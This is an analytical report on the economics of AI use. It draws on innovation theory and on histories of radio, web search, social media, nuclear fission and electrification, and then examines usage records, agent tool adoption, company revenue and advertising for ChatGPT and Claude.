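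When a group of workers grows, the two effects pull in opposite directions. Suppose the number of graduates doubles while the number of other workers stays the same. There are now twice as many buyers for tools that help graduates, but graduates' work also becomes cheaper. For a given level of technology, Acemoglu's model multiplies the relative profit from inventing for graduates by

2^((σ − 1)/σ)

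where σ is the elasticity of substitution between graduates and other workers. If σ is 2, employers can easily use graduates in place of others, so prices fall only moderately and the relative profit rises by 41 per cent. If σ is 0.5, prices fall so far that the relative profit halves.

Both effects apply to AI. The large number of office workers gives developers a reason to automate ordinary work, and the scarcity of AI researchers gives them a reason to automate research. As AI makes code cheap, developers have a reason to keep improving code if it can replace many other inputs. If it can't, chips, robots and laboratory equipment become more valuable in comparison, and invention should shift towards them.

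Medicine can be used to test the market size effect, because population changes can enlarge the market for a drug without any change in the science. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used American population trends and found that a 1 per cent larger potential market brought 4 to 6 per cent more new drugs. Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues, in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, found a much weaker response, with a 10 per cent larger market bringing only 2.5 per cent more. Some of the difference may arise because Acemoglu and Linn included generic drugs, which are copies of existing ones and take little invention, while Dubois and colleagues counted only new chemical entities. Both results suggest that the prospect of more money leads to more invention, but they leave a lot of doubt about how much a government could change by offering more.

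### The Turing Trap

Profitable uses of AI don't always benefit society. In *The Turing Trap*, Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) warns against concentrating on AI that imitates people. The title refers to Alan Turing's proposal to test a machine's intelligence by whether it could pass for a human in conversation. Brynjolfsson distinguishes automation, in which AI replaces workers, from augmentation, in which AI helps them do more. He thinks augmentation ultimately creates far more value, because it leads to new products and services, and that it leaves workers with the power to demand a share of the gains. *Income Inequality, Cause and Cure* (2022) quotes his conclusion that technologists, executives and policymakers have "excess incentives for automation rather than augmentation".

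A company can profit from automation that leaves people worse off overall. Suppose it replaces a worker who earns $50,000 with an AI system that costs $45,000. The company gains $5,000 whether or not the worker finds another job, so it would make the same choice either way. If the worker quickly finds an equally productive job, society also gains $5,000. If the worker stays unemployed, the company and the worker are together $45,000 worse off, not counting the value of the worker's free time.

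*Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) suggests tax breaks or research funding for AI that complements workers, such as tools that help teachers adapt lessons to each pupil. These policies would make the most difference while people still do some parts of a job better than AI. Erdil and Barnett expect AI to outperform people at nearly everything eventually. By then there may be little human work left to augment, and workers would have lost most of their bargaining power. Brynjolfsson's fear that people will come to depend on whoever controls the technology would also be more serious, because the few companies or governments that control AI might then control most of the economy's labour.

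Advertising that only moves sales between rivals is another case where private and social returns differ. Suppose two shoe shops each sell $100 million of shoes a year and make 30 cents of profit on each dollar of sales. One pays $2 million a year for an AI marketing system that wins $10 million of annual sales from the other. Those sales bring in $3 million of profit, $1 million more than the system costs. The other shop then buys the same system and wins its customers back. Both shops are now $2 million a year worse off and the public is buying the same shoes as before, but neither shop can cancel its subscription without losing customers again. The AI company earns $4 million a year from the two subscriptions. Real advertising is usually more useful, since it can tell people about better products or force prices down.

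DeepMind, by contrast, used AlphaFold to predict the structures of about 200 million proteins and gave the predictions away. Hassabis said in an interview (McDowell, 2026) that they could have been hugely valuable as a private asset, and that three million researchers now use AlphaFold. Measuring the value of AI by its revenue would therefore count the shoe advertisements but miss most of the value of AlphaFold.

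In Jones's test, the shoe shops' spending adds nothing to the value of life with AI. If that spending helps pay for a dangerous model, it increases the risk for no benefit.

### Speeding up protective uses first

Differential technology development is the proposal to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that defences are ready before threats arrive. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* says that writing by Vitalik Buterin and Michael Nielsen inspired investment in such defences. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls his version d/acc, short for defensive acceleration.

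Suppose engineered pandemics will become possible in four years, and the vaccines and air filters to stop them will take six. The world would be exposed for two years. If AI doubled the speed of all research, the threat would arrive in two years and the defences in three. The exposure would last only one year but begin sooner, leaving less time to prepare in other ways. If AI doubled the speed of work on defences alone, they would be ready a year before the threat.

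General-purpose models make it hard to speed up defences alone, since knowledge of viruses is dual-use and automated AI research speeds up attack as well as defence. This is a strong objection to any plan that relies on training a general-purpose model to be good only at defence. Governments and companies can still decide who gets access to a model first, as long as its developer keeps control of it. They can also fund defences that need much more than a good design, such as vaccine factories and stockpiles of masks. These are of little use to an attacker, even though the same model might help to design both a vaccine and a weapon. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* judges that the infrastructure drug companies have built since 2010 would probably matter far more in an engineered pandemic than anything AI companies have funded.

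Markets alone are unlikely to produce enough of these defences, because few people pay for protection against a pandemic that hasn't happened. Governments could enlarge the market by promising to buy vaccines in advance, but they might need to spend a lot. If the estimate by Dubois and colleagues applied here, doubling the market would bring only about 19 per cent more treatments. Paying directly for factories and research might work better.

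### Predictions that records can test

These arguments make different predictions about what people should see as AI spreads:

| Argument | What records should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Broad automation | Ordinary work brings in most revenue, and many workers lose their jobs before science speeds up much | A large acceleration in science while most jobs stay the same |
| Science as the main benefit | Major biological discoveries become several times more frequent within a few years of powerful AI | Plenty of AI-generated ideas but few new treatments |
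| AI research first | Developers devote a growing share of their compute and best models to their own research, and AI improves there before other work | AI improves just as early at work that developers don't do themselves |
| Directed technical change | New AI products appear where customers spend most or skilled labour is scarcest | Developers' spending has little to do with markets or wages |
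| Turing Trap | Businesses use AI mainly to do the same work with fewer people | Businesses mostly keep their staff and offer new products |
| Differential technology development | Public money and early access bring defences forward, even though attackers can use similar models | Attackers gain as much as defenders from each new model |

Sales figures can test only some of these predictions. When a bank pays for a chatbot, the payment appears in the AI company's revenue, but when the AI company uses the same model to help design the next model, the work appears in its accounts only as a cost. Comparing the two uses also requires knowing how the company divides its compute between customers and its own research.

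## What earlier technologies were used for

AI companies' records cover only a few years, but people have had decades to find out what radio, nuclear fission and electric power were good for. Web search and social media are younger, but we can already compare how they turned out with early hopes for them. In most of these cases, someone saw early what the technology could do. People were worse at predicting who would pay for it, which use would come first and how long the benefits would take to arrive.

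### Radio and who paid for it

During the First World War, radio was mainly a naval and military tool for sending messages from one point to another, as Barnouw describes in *A Tower in Babel*. Broadcasting to the public began to grow quickly in the United States in 1920, when Westinghouse opened a station in Pittsburgh to give people a reason to buy its receivers. By the end of 1921 the country had 60 stations and 600,000 sets, according to the Herbert Hoover Presidential Library's *Hoover and the Growth of Radio* (2026).

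Nobody had a lasting way to pay for radio programmes. Weeks writes in a thesis on the period that manufacturers, newspapers, churches and schools subsidised most stations before 1924, but performers soon wanted fees and equipment needed replacing. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, called an industry conference in February 1922 and told it that radio's potential for news, education and entertainment must not be "drowned in advertising chatter". Dempsey notes in *The American System*, a history of Hoover's part in broadcasting, that a leading radio magazine suggested several sources of money that year, including rich donors, city budgets and a public fund, but not advertising.

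Advertisers were already on the air in August 1922, when the New York Times complained in *Radio Problem Created by Advertising* (1922) that stations were spoiling concerts by broadcasting the price of eggs. The same year, the telephone company AT&T set up a New York station, WEAF, to try "toll broadcasting", in which advertisers bought airtime and supplied their own programmes. One of the first sponsored shows had banjo music, songs and an announcement that the Gold Dust Corporation was paying. People called this indirect advertising, because the sponsor gave its name without trying to sell anything.

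At another conference, in October 1924, an AT&T representative reported that listeners didn't mind hearing that someone had paid for a programme. Hoover told the same meeting that direct advertising would be "the quickest way to kill broadcasting". AT&T turned out to be right about the public. In a 1925 survey by the radio manufacturer Atwater Kent, only a quarter of those who replied thought there was too much advertising, although Atwater Kent was a sponsor and had an interest in the answer. By 1930 radio advertising was bringing in $100 million. That year the president of the NBC network told the Senate that he opposed direct advertising, by which he meant stating prices, but NBC allowed this a year later. Hoover, by then President, praised advertising in his *Address to the Association of National Advertisers* (1930) as "one of the vital organs of our entire economic and social system".

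Britain instead required anyone with a receiver to buy a ten-shilling licence, and half the fee went to the British Broadcasting Company (BBC). The BBC's chief engineer explained this to the Americans at the 1924 conference, and his audience laughed when he said that everyone, of course, obeyed the law. Hoover thought the fee would be almost impossible to collect and would slow the growth of radio. He also distrusted government control of business.

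A licence fee could probably have paid for American broadcasting. Hoover put the cost of all American broadcasting in 1924 at about $5 million a year. A Boston newspaper editor proposed a fee of $15 per set and expected it to raise $54 million, which implies 3.6 million sets. Another correspondent thought $2 might be enough. If the editor was right about the number of sets and everyone paid, $2 would have raised $7.2 million. Dempsey found no letters against a fee in Hoover's files and thinks the government could have introduced one without much resistance. However, the people who wrote to Hoover about radio weren't a fair sample of the public.

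Much the same technology therefore served advertisers in the United States and licence payers in Britain. This is good evidence that institutions help determine what a technology is used for, but comparing two countries can't show which institutions mattered most. Private companies held most of the important American patents, and Dempsey suspects that this made some kind of commercial system inevitable. Regulators then strengthened that system by reallocating frequencies and broadcasting hours after the Radio Act of 1927, and the number of non-profit stations fell from more than 200 to 65 by 1934. The British system was also risky, because a broadcaster that depends on the government for its income may hesitate to criticise it.

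Radio is the best example of how a use brings in money for further development, which is one of the four ways in which use affects risk. David Sarnoff, who ran the Radio Corporation of America, expected sales of receivers to pay for broadcasting, but a writer in *Radio Broadcast* pointed out that a family buys a set once and wants new programmes every day. Advertising could bring in money for as long as people listened, and it supported national networks that sales of receivers probably couldn't have. AI companies have a similar problem with free users of their chatbots, since every answer costs money to produce, and ChatGPT now carries advertising.

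### Web search and its founders' warning

Before they founded Google as a company, Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". They made this prediction in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998), the paper that introduced their search engine.

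In one example, a search for "cellular phone" on their prototype returned a study of how phones distract drivers as one of the top results. A search company would have trouble justifying that result to phone companies that paid it. They had also noticed that a major search engine didn't return a large airline's homepage when people searched for the airline by name. The airline had bought an expensive advertisement that appeared on those searches, and a better search engine would have made the advertisement unnecessary.

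Brin and Page worried most about hidden bias. One search engine, OpenText, had reportedly sold places at the top of its results, and the uproar helped to ruin it. But a search company could slightly raise the scores of its business partners and slightly lower those of its competitors, and users would have no way to tell. Brin and Page concluded that the world needed a competitive search engine that was transparent and "in the academic realm".

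Google went on to sell advertising. In *For What It's Worth*, the journalist John Battelle (2007) revisited the warning nine years later because of what he called the "increasing creep" in the number of advertisements among Google's results. The advertisements confirm the prediction about where the money would come from, but they are little evidence of bias. A search engine can sell clearly marked advertisements and still rank its other results without bias. As Brin and Page pointed out, outsiders can't easily check whether it does.

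Brin and Page understood well the incentive that advertising creates, and they still built a business on it. An AI developer's sincere statement that advertising will never influence its answers is therefore weak evidence of what the company will do once it has large costs and shareholders. An arrangement that doesn't leave the decision to the company, such as an outside audit or a different source of income, would be more reassuring.

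### Social media and ranking by engagement

Social media companies decide what to show users mainly by predicting what users will react to. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a tweet, share it or spend at least two minutes on it. Designers of these feeds expect engagement to reveal what users value. Like the scores used to train AI models, engagement only approximates the company's goal, which is to satisfy users.

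Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested how well the measure works. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each of them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed, roughly what they would have seen with no ranking. Participants then rated both sets in random order, saying what emotions each tweet expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

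The table shows the difference in ratings between the tweets the algorithm chose and the most recent tweets, in standard deviations, which measure how much the ratings normally vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Rating | Effect of Twitter's algorithm |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
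| Anger the reader felt, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The tweets the algorithm chose were much angrier than the most recent ones, but people wanted them only very slightly more, and they wanted the political tweets it chose less. Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so it was good at what Twitter had designed it to do. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) had earlier also found that Twitter favoured emotional and toxic tweets.

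Milli and colleagues then tried a different ranking. They took the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated and picked the ten that person most wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. Tweets hostile to the other side were about as common as before. So asking people what they want would make their feeds less angry but might isolate them more from opposing views.

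The study covered only the top of the feed at one moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. It also measured reactions to single tweets, and those reactions may fade. Milli and colleagues cite research on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on political hostility over periods of up to three months.

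A newer study suggests how a feed can go against its users' values even though it learns from their behaviour. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values of 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter, with the values expressed in posts they could have seen. People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the correlation between their values and those the algorithm promoted was −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and close to zero for Republicans.

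Replies may be part of the reason. People mostly liked and shared posts that fitted their values, but also replied to posts they disagreed with. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Suppose a feed used only these two signals. A post that a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking and a 0.1 per cent chance of replying to would score 0.10 + 27 × 0.001, or about 0.13. A post that annoys the user might have a 1 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of an angry reply, so it would score 0.28 and appear first. If the user replied, the algorithm would then show them more posts of the same kind. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this explanation experimentally, and their data on what individuals did came from only 149 people.

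Social media illustrates how a system's use affects the behaviour that training rewards. The two studies are good evidence that a system built to maximise engagement will show people things they don't want on reflection. They are weaker evidence against advertising in particular, because neither compared it with subscriptions. Milli and colleagues point out that advertising gives companies a reason to keep people online for longer, but companies that sell subscriptions also want their customers to come back. Ranking posts less by engagement might not reduce engagement much. In one experiment that Milli and colleagues cite, ranking hostile posts lower didn't reduce how often people liked and shared posts.

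### Nuclear fission and the order of uses

The public first learned of nuclear fission as a weapon, but according to the Naval Submarine League, the American government's first spending on it was $1,500 for work towards nuclear-powered submarines. This work included ways of enriching uranium, or increasing its proportion of the isotope that splits most easily. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, adopted one of these methods in 1944 and used it to help make the material for the Hiroshima bomb. The navy didn't have a working prototype of a submarine reactor until 1953.

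The US Navy correctly foresaw that powering submarines would be an important use of fission, but the war led the government to build the bomb first. The government feared a German bomb and would pay almost anything for its own, while submarines were less urgent. Fear of a rival might similarly change which uses of AI are developed first.

Submarine reactors then influenced the design of nuclear power stations. Most of these stations use light water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry away heat and keep the reaction going. A report by NREL, an American government energy laboratory, describes the commercial version as largely an outgrowth of the navy's submarine programme. In the early years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed more likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*.

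The economist Robin Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, explains the result as technological lock-in. A technology often gets better and cheaper as people build more of it, so an early lead can grow until competitors can't catch up, even if they would have been better in the end. Suppose the first light water reactor costs $100 million, the first gas-cooled reactor costs $90 million, and each design becomes 10 per cent cheaper whenever the number built doubles. After the navy has paid for eight light water reactors, the next costs about $73 million. A power company would buy that instead of a $90 million gas-cooled reactor, making light water reactors cheaper still. But if the navy had built eight gas-cooled reactors instead, the next of those would have cost about $66 million.

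Cowan's account fits the order of events well. It is harder to establish that the world got the worse reactor, because nobody built enough of the alternatives to find out how cheap and reliable they would have become. It is clearer that an early customer affected the outcome, since the navy chose a reactor to suit submarines and power companies later adopted the same type.

AI developers could repeat this pattern. If they first perfect agents for writing code and doing AI research, hospitals and schools may later get adapted versions of those agents, trained to pass automatic tests and to work with broad permissions, because adapting them would be cheaper than designing new systems. Software is easier to change than a power station, though, so any lock-in would probably come more from training methods, data and customers' habits than from the programs themselves.

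In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, a programme to encourage peaceful uses of fission. The United States offered other countries research reactors, fuel and training, hoping they would use them for electricity, medicine and agriculture. But a reactor produces plutonium as it runs, and people who know how to reprocess used fuel can extract it for a bomb. In 1974, India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The United States had supplied the reactor's heavy water.

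Most countries that received such help never built a nuclear weapon, but the help made it easier for those that wanted one. Fission therefore illustrates the third way use affects risk, which is by speeding up other technologies. Civilian reactors spread skills and materials that governments could use for weapons, and the submarine programme had already contributed to the first bomb.

A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which take large plants to produce and which inspectors can measure. Dual-use AI could be harder to control once a developer has published a model's weights, because anyone with suitable computers can copy them. But a developer that keeps the weights secret can watch how customers use the model and cut them off, which Canada couldn't do with a reactor in India.

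### Electricity and the rebuilding of factories

The economic historian Paul David writes in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that engineers had recognised by about 1900 that electricity would transform industry. They were right, but the transformation took decades. In 1900, electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove machinery in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*.

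The economic benefits took decades to appear, according to David and Wright (2003) in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*. For about 30 years, American manufacturers' output grew by less than 1 per cent a year relative to the labour and capital they used. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 per cent a year. Thirty years at 1 per cent would have added 35 per cent, while the 1920s alone added about 76 per cent. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, so the cause must have affected nearly all of them.

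The explanation has a lot to do with factory layout. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned a long shaft, and belts connected the shaft to the machines. When factory owners first bought electric motors, they often used each motor to turn a shorter shaft that drove a group of machines. This saved some energy but left the factory much as it was. The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, on a single floor, in a lighter building with no heavy shafts overhead. They could also stop one department without stopping the rest.

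Few owners wanted to tear down a factory that still worked. Electricity was also expensive until its real price fell sharply after about 1914. Larger power stations helped lower the price, as did political changes that largely freed power companies from regulation by town governments. Electricity's share of the power used in manufacturing rose from just over half in 1919 to nearly 80 per cent in 1929.

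Electricity wasn't the only cause of the gains of the 1920s. The United States restricted immigration, and industrial wages rose by 50 to 70 per cent relative to prices, which gave employers a strong reason to use labour more efficiently. David and Wright think electrification and higher wages reinforced each other. In a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), the economist Richard Langlois suggests that America's willingness to let new firms destroy old ones may explain the gains better than any particular technology does. These causes are hard to separate, partly because the government destroyed the original census records for individual factories. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) uses state records of North Carolina manufacturers from 1905 to 1926 instead.

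Of these cases, electricity comes closest to showing the second way use affects risk, through access and authority. A company that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is like a factory owner who attached a motor to the old shafts. The larger gains may come when companies reorganise so that agents can handle whole processes, from a customer's order to the payment of suppliers. But then a fault in the agent can do much more damage. Electrified factories had a mild version of this problem. David and Wright note that these factories were vulnerable to disruption, so employers valued mature and reliable workers more highly.

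This history supports the view that AI is a normal technology that will take decades to change the economy. That view applies best to broad automation, since banks and hospitals have old systems, regulations and trained staff that they can't replace quickly. AI developers don't have to wait for anyone else to reorganise before they automate their own research, so the view applies much less to them. If other businesses adopt AI slowly, AI research is therefore more likely to be automated before the rest of the economy.

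### How far these cases apply to AI

Anyone who looks for technologies that surprised their inventors will find them. The cases here are famous partly because their outcomes were dramatic or ironic, and people write little about inventions that were used as planned. A fairer test would list hundreds of technologies at the time of their invention, record what people expected, and later check what happened.

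Even without this bias, there are too few cases. If whoever paid first had a lasting influence on only half of all technologies, four technologies picked at random would still all show that influence about 6 per cent of the time. The cases also aren't independent. Brin and Page based their warning partly on experience with older media, and social media companies adopted a way of making money that had already worked for radio and search.

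Hindsight also makes it easy to choose whose expectations to count. AT&T's representative was right about listeners when Hoover was wrong, and a magazine writer noticed Sarnoff's mistake about money at the time. A historian who quotes only Hoover and Sarnoff will conclude that nobody could have known. It is more useful to ask whether anyone in 1924 could have told which forecaster to believe. AT&T at least had evidence, since it had run sponsored programmes and watched how listeners reacted. This is a reason to prefer small trials and records of actual use to predictions by prominent people, including the heads of AI companies.

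David warned in *Computer and Dynamo* that the comparison between electricity and computers has many limitations if taken literally. A later paper, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, defends the comparison against sceptics who think the two have little in common. David and Wright also worry that economists now call so many inventions "general purpose technologies" that the idea is "getting out of hand". If lasers and the factory system both qualify, classifying AI as a general purpose technology is little help in predicting how quickly it will spread.

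AI is also more general than any of these technologies. A radio frequency that carries advertisements can't carry a lecture at the same time, which is one reason commercial stations pushed out non-profit ones. The uses of an AI model compete for compute, but one use doesn't have to drive out the others. So advertising's dominance of American radio is a poor guide to what share of AI's work will be advertising.

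The most important difference between AI and these earlier technologies is that AI might take over most of the work of designing its own successor. Electric motors helped factories make more motors, and search engines helped engineers find information, but people still had to work out how to improve the technology. Electricity also spread slowly because people had to redesign buildings, retrain workers and raise money. AI systems might eventually do some of that work, in which case the 40 years that factories needed to adopt electricity would be a poor estimate for AI.

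## What usage records and company accounts show

AI companies keep logs of what people ask their models, and a company that plans to sell shares to the public has to disclose its revenue and costs. These records are better evidence of how people use AI than forecasts are, but the main use depends on whether one counts messages, revenue or compute. Most messages to ChatGPT from individual users ask for everyday help. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, and most of its compute goes to training, research and its own staff's use of Claude.

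### How researchers classify private conversations

Researchers who study chatbot use have to classify conversations without reading them. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Software removed names and other personal details. A language model then read each message with part of the preceding conversation and labelled it by topic, by whether it was for paid work and by what the user wanted. The researchers saw only the labels. They checked the method by trying the same classifiers on public conversations.

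The sample left out business and university accounts, people who weren't logged in, users who gave their age as under 18, and anyone who had refused to let OpenAI train on their messages, so it probably understates homework and confidential business work.

Classifiers also make mistakes, which matter most for rare uses. Suppose a classifier recognises 90 per cent of messages about programming and mislabels 2 per cent of other messages as programming. If programming makes up 4 per cent of messages, the classifier will label 5.5 per cent as programming, which is close enough for most purposes. But a classifier with the same error rates for a dangerous use that made up 0.1 per cent of messages would flag 2.1 per cent, and nearly all of those would be harmless. Conversation statistics are therefore a good guide to common uses, but not to the rare uses that could do the most damage.

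### What people ask ChatGPT

In June 2024, people with individual accounts sent ChatGPT about 213 million messages a day for work and 238 million for other purposes. A year later they sent 716 million for work and 1.9 billion for other purposes. Work use more than tripled, but its share fell from 47 to 27 per cent. Chatterji and colleagues found that the share fell mainly because existing users changed what they asked for, rather than because new users had different interests.

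Nearly 80 per cent of ChatGPT messages fell into three categories: practical guidance (such as a personal workout plan), seeking information (such as the qualifying times for a marathon) and writing. Writing was the most common use at work, and about two-thirds of writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change the user's own text. Tutoring and teaching made up about 10 per cent of all messages and programming only 4.2 per cent.

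Just 1.9 per cent of messages in the random sample were about relationships and personal reflection. Another 2025 analysis, by Zao-Sanders, ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. It drew on examples from Reddit, Quora and online articles, and people may be more likely to write about a chatbot that comforted them than about one that shortened an email. The random sample is much better evidence of how common each use is, though it doesn't measure how much a conversation mattered to the user.

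OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that ChatGPT now has more than a billion users and that the same three categories of use are still the most common. The fastest-growing use is making, analysing and finding images and other media, which reached 7.8 per cent of messages after OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026. People are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT complete a task or create something at work as outside work.

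These figures still cover only individual accounts. According to the notes to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), the data probably underrepresent business and technical uses because they leave out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This gap has become more serious as people have moved work from chatbots to agents.

### What people use Claude for

Claude's users do much more programming. Anthropic (2026) found that in November 2025, computer and mathematical tasks, mostly coding, made up 34 per cent of conversations on the Claude website and app. They made up 46 per cent of use through Anthropic's application programming interface (API), which lets other companies build Claude into their own software. Fixing software errors was the most common single task in both places. Office and administrative work had grown to 13 per cent of API use.

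The same report sorted conversations into automation, where the user hands over a task with little further input, and augmentation, where the user learns from Claude or works on the task with it. On the website and app, 52 per cent were augmentation and 45 per cent automation, although automation had been ahead three months earlier. Automation dominated on the API, which partly fits Brynjolfsson's warning that businesses have too much incentive to automate. But API records don't show whether a business cut its staff or used the time saved to offer something new.

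Anthropic's June 2026 report classified conversations by what Claude produced. It covered ordinary chats and Cowork, an agent for office work. The most common outputs were explanations (17 per cent), documents and reports (15 per cent) and guidance (11 per cent). Code and other technical work made up about a sixth of conversations, but these figures left out Claude Code, where people do much of their programming.

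The report also found that the timing of a sample affects its results. Personal use rose from about 35 per cent of conversations on weekdays to just under 50 per cent at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the American tax deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Anthropic's earlier reports each drew on a single week, so some of the changes between them may have been due more to when the samples were taken than to any trend.

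Conversation counts also don't measure how much effort each conversation takes. Anthropic measured this in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Among work conversations, those that built an app typically used more than three times the median number of tokens, while those that produced an explanation used about a fifth of the median. If 17 of every 100 conversations produced explanations and 3 produced apps, explanations would be almost six times as common, but apps would use more than twice as many tokens in total.

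Tokens are only a rough measure of value. Conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those from the worst-paid third. But pharmacists' tasks used only a twentieth as many tokens as those of statistical assistants, who earn about a third as much.

The same records also give evidence of how much authority people give AI. When someone wrote a blog post in chat or Cowork, the median conversation took 13 rounds of discussion. In Claude Code, the median session that produced a blog post contained one human instruction. Anthropic also rated how much each conversation left Claude to decide, from 1 to 5. Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average, mostly because people left more to Claude on the same kinds of task. A gap of 0.26 points remained when both products used Sonnet, one of Anthropic's mid-sized models. So the product built around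 a model affects how freely the model acts, though people who choose Claude Code may also be more willing to delegate.

### Agents that act

Chat records show little about what agents can do to other computer systems. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) instead studies agents' tools, the programs that let an agent search a database, edit a file or send a payment. Developers often publish these tools in packages called servers, which follow the Model Context Protocol standard. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools from public servers created between November 2024 and February 2026.

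A language model sorted the tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that act by changing something outside the agent. Fourteen experts each checked 100 tools and agreed with 81 per cent of the labels. Stein then estimated how popular each kind of tool was from monthly download figures, which were available for about a fifth of the servers. Tools that act rose from 27 to 65 per cent of downloads over the 16 months. Much of the increase came from tools that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer, which are harder to restrict than single-purpose tools.

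Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, because a developer may install a server and never run it, or reinstall it on every new machine. Stein also had to count each installation as one use of every tool on the server. One download of a server with eight tools that act and two that read would add eight uses to the first group and two to the second, even if the agent only read data. The study also did not cover companies' private tools. It is therefore better evidence of a trend than of the exact share of agents' work that involves action. The trend also appeared among tools from registered companies, where the share for action tools rose from 21 to 71 per cent.

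Software development and other computing work accounted for 67 per cent of the tools and 90 per cent of server downloads. This supports the argument that AI developers automate work like their own first, although the sample favours programmers. On Smithery, a service that also counts use of servers running on other companies' computers, computing work's share was about 80 per cent.

Most tools that take actions support work with moderate consequences, such as editing files. Even in high-stakes occupations, the tools usually handle less critical parts of the job. Medical tools, for example, process images but don't authorise prescriptions. Finance is the main exception. The number of public servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, and some can send cryptocurrency, which is hard to recover after a mistake.

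### Who pays for AI

OpenAI has far more users than Anthropic but earns less. In April 2025, ChatGPT had more than ten times as many visitors as Claude, according to an estimate cited by Chatterji and colleagues. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion and OpenAI's was $6.7 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue*.

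Much of the difference comes from who their customers are. Businesses provided about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in October 2025, according to a Reuters report carried in Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic στοχεύει σχεδόν να τριπλασιάσει τα ετήσια έσοδά της το 2026* (2025). The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win After Buzzkill Cutbacks* (2026) reported in March that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said about 60 per cent of its revenue came from consumers and 40 per cent from businesses. If both companies' shares still held in the second quarter of 2026, businesses supplied about $12 billion of their combined $18.3 billion in revenue, or roughly two-thirds.

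A small number of large customers matter a lot. By September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Around 250 of them had each brought in at least $10 million. A customer of that size can influence what Anthropic trains its next model to do in a way that an individual user can't.

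If Erdil and Barnett are right about broad automation, ordinary work will bring in most of the revenue. These figures are consistent with that, but they show only who the customers are. A bank, for example, might use Claude to answer customers or to write software. As of October 2025, Claude Code alone accounted for almost $1 billion of Anthropic's roughly $7 billion in annual revenue, and other companies were paying to use Claude in their own coding tools.

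Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026), in *Where can AI be used?*, matched 13,275 AI applications and 20.8 million robots to a detailed list of work activities, then estimated the market value of the systems in each activity. Activities that involve information accounted for 72 per cent of the value and physical activities for 12 per cent. Over 60 per cent of the value was in 1.6 per cent of activities. So far, people are paying for AI to do a narrow range of work, which is far from broad automation, though AI could spread to other work later.

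### Advertising in ChatGPT

Most people who use ChatGPT don't pay for it. Sam Altman said at Harvard in May 2024 that he thought of advertising as a last resort for OpenAI. In February 2026 the company began testing advertisements in the United States, according to Mint's *OpenAI's ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days*. The ads appear on the free plan and on a subscription called Go. By June, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, was telling reporters, "We are clearly in the advertising business now," as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Touts Progress in 19-Week-Old Ad Business* (2026).

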